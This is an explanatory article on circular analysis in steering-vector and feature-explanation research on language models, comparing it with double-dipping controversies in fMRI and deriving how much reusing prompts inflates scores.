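# Circular analysis in deriving and testing steering vectors and feature explanations

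## Steering vectors, feature explanations and the ways data get used twice

Circular analysis, also called double dipping, means using the same data to select or fit something and then to measure it, when the selection would affect the measurement even if there were no real effect. The name comes from neuroscience, where the error was once common in brain-imaging papers. It can also affect two procedures that researchers use to study and control language models. In steering, they compute a vector from a set of prompts and add it to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. In automated explanation, one language model describes in words what makes a small component of another model active. Both procedures start with a small set of examples and end with a score, and it is easy to use the same examples to produce the vector or explanation and to score it.

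### Activations and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds information from the earlier text. A token's activation at a given layer is its list of numbers after that layer. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied Llama 2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. One can treat each activation as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Some human concepts, such as sentiment and truthfulness, seem to correspond roughly to directions in that space, which researchers call concept directions.

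The commonest way to find one is the difference in means: the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it. Braun's examples come in pairs. One pair offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, once with the impatient answer already filled in and once with the patient one. Braun records the activation at the answer letter in both versions and subtracts. The result should contain whatever separates a short-sighted choice from a patient one, but it also contains accidents of that pair, such as the difference between the letters A and B. Averaging over many pairs is supposed to wash the accidents out. With n pairs, and with aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ for the two activations of pair i, the steering vector is

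v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n, where dᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻.

To steer, the researcher replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with h + αv while the model writes its answer. The strength α is positive to push toward the behaviour and negative to push away from it. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives the same recipe, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it alongside an older variant that subtracts a single pair of prompts without averaging.

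Researchers can also use a direction to read a concept from a model's activations. Without changing the model, they compute the dot product w·h of the direction w with an activation h, which gives one number per text. The direction reads the concept well if texts with the concept mostly get higher numbers than texts without it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared reading with steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, using a range of directions between the plain difference in means and a version corrected for the spread within each class. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked well for steering were closer to the plain difference in means than those that worked well for reading. A reading score therefore cannot replace a steering score, and each can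 be circular in its own way.

Suppose a researcher wants a politeness vector and writes 50 pairs of prompts. That is an ordinary number; *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour. The prompts might resemble a real pair from *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), "Respond diplomatically to criticism from a colleague" and "Reply bluntly to someone who criticized you." The researcher runs all 100 prompts through the model, records the activation at the last token of each, and averages the 50 differences between paired activations to get a vector. Nothing has gone wrong so far, but nobody knows yet whether the vector has anything to do with politeness.

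### Features and their explanations

The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything a person could name. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few components out of many, in the hope that these components, called SAE features, will be easier to interpret. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs in which fewer than 60 features are active at once, but the total is as high as 131,000, too many for a team of people to describe by hand.

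Language models write the explanations instead. The method dates from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to write and score explanations of all 307,200 neurons (the model's built-in units) in GPT-2. The procedure for SAE features is much the same. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, note where the feature is active, and collect some of those passages as activating examples. They show these to a language model, the explainer, with the active tokens marked. A 2024 post by the research group EleutherAI gave three such passages, with "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" marked. Most people would say this feature responds to idioms, and a competent explainer should write something similar. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature.

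Explaining a feature is harder than it looks from the three passages about idioms. EleutherAI also discuss a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" is too broad, and one that mentions only "stop" after "don't" is too narrow, though the narrow one will look perfect to anyone whose examples all happen to contain "don't".

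A second language model, the scorer, therefore has to use the explanation to predict where the feature is active. Three scores are in common use:

- Simulation tests whether the scorer can predict how strongly the feature activates on each token of a text.
- Detection tests whether the scorer can pick the texts that activate the feature out of a mixed set.
- Fuzzing tests whether the scorer can tell if the marked tokens in a text are the ones that fit the explanation.

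*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes the scorer as working on held-out examples, which the explainer was not given.

For the second invented example, suppose a feature is active on expressions of regret and an explainer gets 20 activating texts. Twenty is again a realistic size. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a fuzzing run with twenty activating and five non-activating examples, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. By bad luck, all 20 texts in the invented sample are e-mails from companies to unhappy customers, so the explainer writes "apologies from businesses to their customers".

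### What makes an analysis circular

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) provides the standard definition. It states that using one data set both to select something and to analyze it distorts the results whenever the reported statistic is not independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that there is no effect. By this definition, an analysis is circular if the way the researcher chose the vector or feature would push the score up even if the vector did nothing or the feature had no pattern.

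Kriegeskorte and colleagues count weighting as a continuous form of selection, so selection includes deriving a steering vector, which is a set of weights, one for each of the thousands of numbers in an activation. They also point out that noise affects even the fitting of a single mean. The difference in means is therefore still a fit, although it involves no training or optimiser and people sometimes treat it as too simple to go wrong in this way.

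Reusing data is harmless when the choice made from it cannot affect the score under the null hypothesis. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their main layer in advance, at about 0.44 of each model's depth. No result guided that choice, so it cannot have inflated any result. Two data sets can also be independent when they share a source. In brain imaging, for example, both can come from the same volunteer, provided the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other.

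Circular analysis differs from overfitting, though people often confuse the two. Overfitting means that a vector or explanation picks up chance patterns in its examples along with real ones. Every fit does this to some degree, and it need not mislead anyone. If a researcher tests an overfitted politeness vector on new prompts, it will get a mediocre score that accurately reflects how well it works. The analysis becomes circular when the researcher tests the vector on the same chance patterns it picked up.

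Multiple comparisons can lead to the same kind of selection error as circular analysis. Someone who tests 100 useless vectors at the 1% significance level should expect about one to pass, and reporting that one as a discovery would be a mistake. Standard corrections account for the number of tests. They are hard to apply to a direction averaged from 50 differences, because averaging fits the direction to the sample without producing a list of candidates to count.

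Leaked test data are a separate problem from double dipping. Splitting the prompts prevents double dipping, but if the evaluation prompts were in the text used to pretrain the model, the model may still do well on them from memory. A researcher can also double dip with newly written prompts that no model has been trained on.

### Derive, tune, score

An experiment of either kind uses data for up to three purposes.

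| Use | Politeness vector | Feature explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Derive | Compute the vector from contrasting prompts | Write the sentence from activating texts |
| Tune | Choose the layer and the strength | Choose the explainer's instructions, or the best of several sentences |
| Score | Measure the effect to be reported | Measure how well the sentence predicts activity |

A steering vector has prompts for derivation, tuning and testing, and a feature explanation has corresponding data. The analysis becomes circular when the data used for scoring overlap with the data used for derivation or tuning.

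**Deriving and scoring on the same prompts.** Suppose the researcher with the politeness vector wants to know how well it reads politeness, and checks it on the 50 pairs it came from. The score of pair i is the gap between its polite and its blunt prompt along the vector, which is v·dᵢ. Write out the average inside v and the score splits in two:

v·dᵢ = (dᵢ·dᵢ)/50 + (the sum of dⱼ·dᵢ over the other 49 pairs)/50.

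The first part is the self-term, which comes from the pair's own contribution to the direction. It is a squared length, so it can never be negative. The second part measures whether the other pairs agree with this one, which is what the researcher wants to know. If a coin flip decides which prompt in each pair counts as polite, the second part averages out to zero over many flips, but the self-term stays positive. The expected score is therefore positive even when the labels are random.

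For example, suppose two pairs in two dimensions have differences (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Their average is (½, ½), and each difference scores +½ on it. A third pair whose difference is equally likely to be (1, 0) or (−1, 0) scores zero on average. In a real model, the size of the self-term relative to the rest of the score depends on the number of pairs and on how the activations vary.

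If the researcher instead tests steering by adding v to the same blunt prompts and rating the replies, algebra alone no longer determines the result, because the later layers transform the steered activations. The test still overlaps with the data used to derive v, since at strength 1 each blunt prompt's own pair moves it one fiftieth of the way toward its polite twin, in addition to the shift from the other 49 pairs.

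Braun, for example, measured how well positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction using the training activations, so self-terms enter the figure and probably inflate it. Braun mainly uses the figure to test whether separation predicts how well a behaviour can be steered. This use is safer because steering is measured on 500 prompts kept strictly separate from the 250 used for training.

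**Tuning and scoring on the same prompts.** Suppose the researcher avoids that mistake by writing 30 new test prompts, and then has to choose a layer and a strength. The researcher tries ten layers and five strengths, rates the replies to the 30 prompts under all 50 settings, and reports the rating of the best setting. Ratings are noisy, so even if the vector did nothing, one setting would still rate highest, and its rating would tend to be above the true average because it was chosen for being high. The new prompts are separate from the derivation, but they are used for both tuning and scoring. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) avoids this by withholding 10% of its sentence beginnings from the evaluation and using them only to choose the layer and the strength.

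**Reusing the explainer's examples for scoring.** In the regret example, the scorer receives the explanation "apologies from businesses to their customers" and has to pick the activating texts out of a mixed set. If the activating half of that set is the same 20 e-mails the explainer saw, the scorer should find nearly all of them. But the feature is also active on a politician's statement of regret and on a letter from a repentant brother. A fresh sample would include passages like these, and the scorer would reject them, which would show that the explanation is too narrow. Scoring on the reused e-mails cannot reveal this. The explainer never saw the non-activating texts, so the scorer's success in rejecting them is valid evidence, and only the result on the activating half is inflated.

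This error can occur even when the texts share no real pattern. An explainer given 20 texts with nothing in common will probably still produce a sentence, perhaps one that mentions parcels, hospital visits and football because several of the texts do. A scorer given that sentence can then recognise those texts. Explanations have to be short, which limits how many accidental details they can include, but a single sentence can still include a few. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) prevents this by drawing the explainer's and scorer's examples from separate sets of articles, of about 500,000 tokens each.

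## What brain imaging learned from the same error

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the brain as a proxy for neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into about 100,000 small blocks, called voxels, and measures each one every two or three seconds. Researchers can't discuss that many voxels individually, so they select a few, and the error came from how they selected them.

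In a typical circular analysis, volunteers look at pictures of faces and houses. For every voxel, the researcher subtracts the average response to houses from the average response to faces, a difference neuroscientists call a contrast. The researcher keeps the voxels whose contrast passes some threshold and calls them the region of interest. Then the researcher averages the same recordings over that region and publishes a bar chart with a tall bar for faces and a short one for houses.

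The chart mostly repeats the evidence used to select the voxels. As with the best of the politeness vector's 50 settings, part of the selected voxels' score is luck, because their noise favours faces on average. In fresh recordings that noise would average out and the gap between the bars would shrink, or disappear if the voxels had no real preference.

### Demonstrations on data without the effect

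Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated an experiment that used a strict threshold and contained a region that really was active, which a careful researcher might hope would be enough to avoid the error. The simulated brain had 18,000 voxels and went through four conditions, A, B, C and D. A block of 100 voxels in the middle responded equally to A and B, and not at all to C or D. They searched for voxels with the contrast A minus D, using a threshold that would let noise alone produce a region in only 5% of experiments, and found a region in the right place.

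They then compared A with B inside the region they had found. The true difference is zero, so a sound test at the 5% level should find a difference in about five of every 100 experiments. Theirs found one in 20 of 100, and in 9 of 100 at the 1% level. The excess arose because the contrast A minus D included voxels at the edge of the region whose noise happened to be high during A. It did not select for high noise during B, so the response to A seemed stronger than the response to B. The distortion disappeared when they used independent data to define the region.

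Selection biased this simulation's test of A minus B because both used condition A, even though the voxels weren't selected for that difference. The same thing can happen in steering. Suppose a researcher picks the layer where a politeness vector does best against no steering, then compares the vector with a rival method on the same prompts. The comparison is biased toward the vector, even though the researcher never looked at the rival when choosing the layer.

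Their other demonstration shows that an analysis can be circular even when the data are split into training and test sets. Volunteers in a real experiment looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues wanted to know whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, reflects the type of object and the judgement task. They used all the data to select every voxel that differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered runs. The classifier identified both the object type and the task with more than 90% accuracy.

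The analysis did equally well on random numbers. The split into odd and even runs was sound, but the researchers had already used all the runs to select voxels, which favoured voxels whose noise happened to agree between the training and test halves. When they selected voxels without the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object type fell to about 75% and stayed significant. The task finding was therefore entirely an artefact and the object-type finding was real but inflated, although both had looked equally convincing before the correction.

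A researcher could make the same mistake with SAE features by using all the prompts to pick the 20 features that best distinguish polite from blunt text, then splitting the prompts, training a classifier on one half and reporting its accuracy on the other. The researcher could truthfully report that the classifier was not trained on the test prompts, even though those prompts helped select its features.

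### How common it was, and what to do instead

To find out how common circular analyses were, Kriegeskorte and colleagues read every fMRI paper published in 2008 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Of 134 papers, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis in which the selection was not independent of the result. Another 20 gave too little information to tell. The survey counted a paper even if its main claim rested on a different analysis, and it could not measure how large the distortions were, so the 57 papers were not necessarily wrong.

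They propose that researchers first ask whether they need to select a region at all. A map of the whole brain, corrected for the number of tests, requires no selection. A researcher who does need a region should show that the way of choosing it could not influence the result if there were no real effect. Choosing by anatomy meets this requirement, because the location of the amygdala, for example, does not depend on the recordings, and the researcher can then use all the data. Otherwise, the researcher should select the region using one part of the data and measure the effect in another. Cross-validation, in which each part takes a turn as test data, is also fine if the researcher repeats the selection from scratch each time. Where none of this is possible, they suggest simulating how much the selection distorts the result or, as a last resort, marking the biased bars in the figure so that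 readers do not rely on them.

They also warn against claiming independence too easily. Suppose a researcher selects voxels by the sum of their average responses to A and B, and then tests the difference between those averages. The two quantities look unrelated. But if each measurement has noise variance σ², and the researcher has n_A independent measurements of A and n_B of B, the covariance between the noise in the sum and the noise in the difference is

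σ²/n_A − σ²/n_B,

which is zero only if n_A = n_B. With fewer measurements of B, the average for B is noisier, the selection favours voxels where that noise is high, and the test leans against A. An experiment with 80 polite prompts and 20 blunt ones would have the same problem if the researcher picked features by adding their two average activations.

### Correlations that were too high

The argument became heated over a different kind of study, one that correlates brain activity with personality or emotion across people. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) began with reported correlations that seemed too high. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of .88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Another reported .96 between proneness to anxiety and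 a region's response to angry speech.

Such numbers are suspicious because measurements are noisy. If people's scores change when they retake a questionnaire, the scores cannot correlate perfectly with anything. The usual formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other),

where reliability is the correlation between two rounds of the same measurement. Vul and colleagues put the reliability of personality scales at no more than about .8 and that of fMRI measures at about .7. Even a perfect true relationship should then give an observed correlation of √(.8 × .7), a little under .75; they use .74 as the ceiling. Later measurements suggest they were generous. *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive Theory of Mind* cites work by Elliott and colleagues that found reliabilities of only about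 .13 to .37 for a social-cognition task repeated months apart. With a questionnaire reliability of .8, those figures give a ceiling somewhere between .32 and .54.

Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations of this kind. The methods sections rarely explained how the researchers had chosen their voxels, so Vul's team e-mailed them to ask and received answers for 53 articles. In 28 of those articles (53%), the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. When Vul's team applied this procedure to simulated experiments with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, it produced correlations of around .8 and tidy scatter plots.

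Circular analysis can also produce a false difference between groups. One of the surveyed studies reported that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy at .88 in men and −.03 in women, while another region showed .88 in women and −.07 in men. The researchers had picked the insula location because of its correlation in men and the other location because of its correlation in women. Each high number is therefore circular and each low number is not, and random data could have produced the same apparent sex difference. The same problem can arise in steering. If a researcher picks the layer where a vector changes politeness the most, and then shows that it changes politeness but not honesty, some of that apparent specificity comes from the choice of layer.

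### The replies

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, objected that Vul and colleagues had misdescribed the method. They argued that the whole-brain search is the only statistical test. It shows that a region correlates reliably with the personality measure, and the number reported afterwards only describes what the search found. They also ran a simulation in which noise alone rarely produced large correlations in samples of typical size, and they disputed the reliability ceiling. They estimated that the reported correlations were inflated by only about .12.

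Some of this is right, and Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) conceded part of it in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”*. A properly corrected search can validly establish that a correlation exists. The ceiling of .74 is the average correlation to expect if the underlying relationship is perfect, so a small sample can exceed it by luck. But luck is a poor explanation for what they found, because 66 of the 78 correlations above .74 came from circular analyses. The surveyed studies had 18 people on average, but the ones that reported correlations of .8 averaged 12 and never had more than 16.

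Vul and colleagues found researchers treating the numbers as measures of strength, which undermines the claim that the numbers were only descriptive. In one article, researchers compared a circular brain correlation with an ordinary questionnaire correlation and concluded that the brain measure explained nearly five times as much of the variation between people, 74% against 16%.

The estimate of .12 also has problems, because it comes from comparing the survey's circular correlations with its non-circular ones. Journals mostly publish significant results, so the non-circular correlations are probably inflated too, which makes them a poor baseline. Reanalysing the original data is a much better method, but Vul and colleagues knew of only one case. Russell Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford took a published data set and used cross-validation to keep the choice of region separate from the measurement.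 A correlation of about .81 fell to about .56. Poldrack and Mumford considered the bias relatively small, and pointed out that correlations above .8 can also appear in independently chosen regions. Vul and colleagues described the same result as an overestimate by at least a factor of two. Both descriptions are defensible, because the correlation lost less than a third of its value but the share of variation explained fell by more than half, from about 66% to about 31%. One data set can't show how much the correlations in the other studies were inflated.

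Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. With 10 people, a voxel needs a correlation of about .72 to pass a one-sided test at p < 0.01, so every voxel that passes will appear strongly correlated, whatever its true correlation. With 18 people, it needs only about .54. The two explanations are compatible, because a high threshold inflates results when researchers report the size of the correlations that passed it.

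Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, thought the case was overstated and its main points were already familiar to the field. Vul and colleagues themselves cite a demonstration from 1950, in which the psychometrician Edward Cureton used random outcomes to choose the items for a test and then found that the test predicted those same outcomes well. Cureton's interpretation of all such results was "Baloney!" Although the error was already known, 28 of 53 articles still contained it.

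A year later, critics and defenders answered the same questions in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, by Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues. The five contributors agree that circularity inflates estimates of effect size, but they think it uncommon for circularity to create a finding out of nothing. Thomas Nichols, one of the defenders, adds that the bias shrinks toward zero as the true effect grows relative to the noise. They disagree about whether to publish circular estimates. Nichols would allow them with a clear label if a valid test had already detected the effect, whereas Vul and Kriegeskorte would leave them out.

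### What changed afterwards

Vul and Pashler (2012), in *Voodoo and circularity errors*, report that biased correlations, the worst practice, had become quite rare and that cross-validation appeared more often in the literature. This is the impression of two participants in the dispute, and they did not repeat the survey. They had also urged researchers to reanalyse existing data, but researchers gain little by shrinking their own published findings, and three years later the only reanalysis Vul and Pashler knew of was still Poldrack and Mumford's.

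Recent papers show the reform in practice. *Context-dependent abstraction of temporal relationships during naturalistic episodic memory*, a 2026 study with 17 volunteers, defined the region for each volunteer using data from the other 16, then measured that volunteer's response in it. This produced 17 slightly different regions, each defined without data from the person it was tested on. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, also from 2026, uses the same method alongside regions taken from anatomy and earlier studies. *Harnessing slow event-related fMRI to investigate trial-level brain-behavior relationships during object identification* takes a different approach. It selected voxels by their average response to a task, then tested whether trial-to-trial changes in the response tracked behaviour. These examples don't show how common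 such precautions are, but the first two papers treat theirs as routine enough to explain in a few sentences.

According to Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, neuroimaging figures still usually select results by hiding everything below the significance threshold. A reader sees a few bright spots on a blank brain and may conclude that nothing happened elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues recommend fading the weaker results instead of removing them.

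### The dead salmon is about something else

The best-known cautionary tale in brain imaging illustrates a different mistake, though it often comes up in discussions of double dipping. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis flagged some voxels as responding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that the analysis failed to correct for multiple comparisons. Among 100,000 voxels, some will pass a significance test by chance, and a proper correction removes them.

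No such correction removes circularity. Vul and Pashler point out that correction makes the overestimate worse, because it raises the threshold a voxel has to clear. In the example with 10 people, tightening the test from p < 0.01 to p < 0.001 raises the smallest correlation that can pass from about .72 to about .85. The researcher reports fewer false voxels, but those that remain show even stronger correlations. Correction helps researchers tell whether an effect exists, but they need independent data to estimate its size.

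The two errors can occur in the same paper. Vul and colleagues found that several studies in their survey accepted any cluster of 10 neighbouring voxels that each passed p < 0.005, a rule the researchers believed was very strict. When Vul and colleagues simulated the rule on noise for one of these studies, it produced a cluster nearly every time. A sound rule would have required 41 voxels. This is the same error that the salmon study demonstrated. If the researcher then uses the same data to measure the effect in the false cluster, the effect will look large even though it is only noise.

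In 2006 a group reported that individual voxels in a face-selective brain area had stable preferences for various other objects. Baker and colleagues applied the same analysis to voxels from inside the nose, where there are no neurons, and found a similar variety of stable preferences. The method was double dipping, so it produced these preferences even without neural activity.

In AI research, "dead salmon" now has a broader meaning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies it to any analysis that still returns an explanation when run on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism, such as a network with random weights. Circularity can cause this, but so can other faults. Calling an analysis a dead salmon therefore doesn't identify which fault a researcher needs to fix.

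### Where the parallel holds

Layers, directions and SAE features correspond to voxels, because the researcher selects among them or weights them. Prompts correspond to scans. A researcher who searches 131,000 SAE features for the one that differs most between polite and blunt prompts, and then reports the difference on those same prompts, is repeating the faces-and-houses analysis with different subject matter.

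A steering vector is a set of continuous weights, much like a simple classifier that Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe. The classifier weights each voxel by its t value for A minus B, which is the difference between the two averages divided by its uncertainty. A difference in means is the same thing without the division. They expect continuous weights to overfit more than a region does, partly because a region has to be one connected patch of brain. The numbers in an activation have no neighbours, so no such constraint applies to them, and in this respect steering is more exposed to the error than the brain imaging studies that made it famous.

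### Where it breaks

Brain recordings and model activations differ mainly in their noise. Recordings of the same person looking at the same picture vary from scan to scan, while running the same prompt through the same model twice gives identical activations, apart from small rounding differences. Double dipping can still occur in models because the results depend on which prompts the researcher happened to use. In the 2010 discussion, Kriegeskorte separates measurement noise within a person from variation between people. Model activations have almost none of the first but plenty of the second, with prompts in the place of people. Another researcher would have written 50 different prompt pairs, with other accidents of wording, and got a somewhat different vector.

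With a language model, the researcher therefore has to split the data between prompts, as the memory study with 17 volunteers split it between people. In fMRI, a researcher can often select on the odd-numbered runs and measure on the even-numbered ones, because the measurement noise differs between them. Running the same prompts through a language model again doesn't help, because the second set of activations is identical to the first and every pair's self-term is unchanged. Nichols similarly points out that two halves of one person's data are not independent for conclusions about the population, since that person's peculiarities appear in both.

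Steering experiments do have one source of noise that a rerun can reduce. When a model samples its replies at random, the same prompt gives different replies, and the person or model rating them may be inconsistent too. If a researcher chooses the steering strength using one batch of replies and reports the rating of a second batch to the same prompts, luck in the sampling no longer inflates the score, but luck in the choice of prompts still does.

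Brain imaging also had a warning sign that this field lacks. Vul and colleagues became suspicious because the correlations were higher than noisy instruments should allow. A model's activations repeat almost exactly, so their reliability is close to 1 and puts almost no limit on how well a direction can separate two sets of prompts. A reviewer therefore can't tell from perfect separation alone whether the analysis was circular or the concept is easy to read.

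New data is usually easier to collect for steering vectors than for fMRI. Nichols defended some compromises in fMRI on the grounds that researchers lack the time and money to run every experiment twice. Scanning thirty more volunteers takes weeks, while thirty more prompts usually take an afternoon to write and a few minutes to run. There are exceptions, such as a behaviour that appears in only a handful of known transcripts. But the excuse, which was at least understandable in brain imaging, doesn't apply to an ordinary politeness vector.

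Lieberman, Berkman and Wager's defence, that the search only needs to show that some effect exists, doesn't help much here either. Adding almost any vector to a model's activations will change its output if the strength is high enough. People who build or judge a steering vector want to know how far it moves the behaviour, and circular analysis gets the size of that effect wrong.

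## How much fitting and selecting on the scored prompts can inflate a result

Testing a difference-in-means vector on the prompts used to derive it can inflate the score by a very large amount, which can be calculated with simple algebra. If fifty pairs of prompts are labeled by coin flip, the resulting "politeness" vector can easily score the prompt labeled polite higher in 46 of them. Picking the best of many layers and strengths also inflates the score, usually by less.

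### The self-term

The score of pair i is its self-term plus a part that measures how far the other pairs agree with it. With n pairs, and with v₋ᵢ for the average of the other n − 1 differences, the split is

v·dᵢ = |dᵢ|²/n + ((n − 1)/n) v₋ᵢ·dᵢ.

Even with 50 pairs, where each pair supplies only 2% of the vector, the self-term can make most scores positive when the differences are pure noise. Suppose the noise is spread evenly over 100 independent directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Then |dᵢ|² is a sum of 100 squares, so it is about 100. The dot product of the differences from two different pairs also has 100 terms, but the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, leaving something like 10 or −10. The self-term is therefore about 100/50 = 2, while the other 49 pairs together contribute about ±10 × √49/50, or ±1.4. The score is positive unless the other pairs' total contribution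 is below −2, which happens about 8% of the time.

Rearranging the formula removes the self-term:

v₋ᵢ·dᵢ = (n v·dᵢ − |dᵢ|²)/(n − 1).

The right-hand side uses only stored activations, so computing this leave-one-out score requires no new runs of the model. In the earlier example with differences (1, 0) and (0, 1), each pair scored ½. The self-term is also ½, so the corrected score is 0, as it should be when the two differences are orthogonal.

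Statisticians have studied this problem for decades under the name resubstitution, which means testing a classifier on its own training data. Zollanvari (2010), in *Analytic Study of Performance of Error Estimators for Linear Discriminant Analysis*, analyzed how resubstitution and leave-one-out behave for linear discriminants, which are closely related to the difference in means. *Classification and Error Estimation for Discrete Data* describes the same pattern for a simpler classifier that sorts examples into bins. Resubstitution underestimates the error most when there are many bins and few examples. This bias vanishes as the sample grows, and leave-one-out removes it.

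Leave-one-out scores are still noisy, though. *The Illusion of Distribution-Free Small-Sample Classification in Genomics* warns that an unbiased estimate can vary so much that it is no more accurate than the biased one. The scores of different pairs also depend on each other, because the product dᵢ·dⱼ enters the scores of both pair i and pair j. In pure noise, this makes the variance of the average leave-one-out score twice the value calculated by treating the 50 scores as independent. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, also cross-validated classifiers on pure noise, and in their main tests the scores varied 1.20 to 1.31 times as much as the formula for independent data predicts. A leave-one-out score slightly above chance therefore needs a wider error bar than it usually gets.

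### What noise alone scores

The example with 100 directions generalises. Let S be the covariance matrix of the differences, which records how much each number varies from pair to pair and which numbers vary together. Its trace, tr S, is the total variance. If there is no real effect, the self-term averages tr S/n. The rest of the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of √((n − 1) tr(S²))/n. Dividing the first by the second gives √(D/(n − 1)), where

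D = (tr S)²/tr(S²)

is the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio. For all but tiny samples one can write n instead of n − 1. If the rest of the score is roughly normal, the share of pairs on the right side is about

Φ(√(D/n)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The same formula gives the AUROC when a researcher compares n polite texts with n unrelated blunt ones. The AUROC is the probability that a random polite text scores higher than a random blunt one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here D comes from the spread of activations within each class.

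| Pairs (n) | D = 10 | D = 25 | D = 100 | Held-out pairs, any D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2,500 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Every number in the table comes from a meaningless vector. The held-out figure is an average, so the result of any one test will differ from it. By a standard formula that Hai and Li use, the AUROC of such a vector on 50 new polite texts and 50 new blunt ones has a standard deviation of about 0.06.

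The derivation assumes that the pairs are independent, nothing real separates the two sides, and the differences have similar lengths. If a few pairs have much larger differences than the rest, they dominate the vector and the others fall closer to chance, so the formula overstates the share. The formula also overstates the AUROC for matched pairs. Subtracting within a pair cancels the topic the two prompts share, but the AUROC compares prompts from different pairs, so variation in topic adds spread.

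In an independent check, Hai and Li generated noise with 768 dimensions and 300 examples, with no true difference between the classes. They then estimated the separation, which is the distance between the class averages in units of the spread within them. The naive estimate was 3.24, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99 by their formula, Φ(s/√2) for a separation of s. The formula above also gives 0.99 with 150 examples per class and D of about 768, because their measure rescales the data so that every direction counts equally. When they estimated the difference between the classes separately on two halves of the data and combined the two estimates, the separation fell to 0.50. It did not reach zero, probably because a separation cannot be negative, so noise can only push it up.

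### How large the effective dimension is

The participation ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and equals the number of dimensions in the activation if the variation is equal in every direction. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses it to measure how varied language models' answers are, after subtracting the mean, whose direction would otherwise dominate the result.

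The participation ratio in language models is usually far below the width, but published values differ a lot. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small 12-layer models with 768-dimensional activations. Their participation ratio dropped to about 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the last one. For models of the same width, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports an average of 98 to 107 over the first five layers, but it measures the vectors that each layer holds for the tokens of the vocabulary, which need not vary in the same way as activations on running text. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that what a single layer adds to the activation in Llama clusters in about 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. This is a looser count than the participation ratio, so it cannot be used directly in the formula.

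Inflation may not be any worse in larger models. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) covers 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and the participation ratio did not rise with width in the parts of the activation the paper examines.

None of these figures describes the differences between polite and blunt prompts, which are what matter here. Those differences will vary in more ways across 50 pairs about work, family and cooking than across 50 pairs made from one template. A researcher can estimate D from the pairs, but calculating it directly from their sample covariance gives too low an answer. The covariance of 50 differences spans at most 49 directions, so a true D of 100 would come out at about 33, and the researcher would expect noise to score 0.79 when it actually scores 0.92. Estimating tr(S²) from the squared dot products of different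 pairs avoids most of this error.

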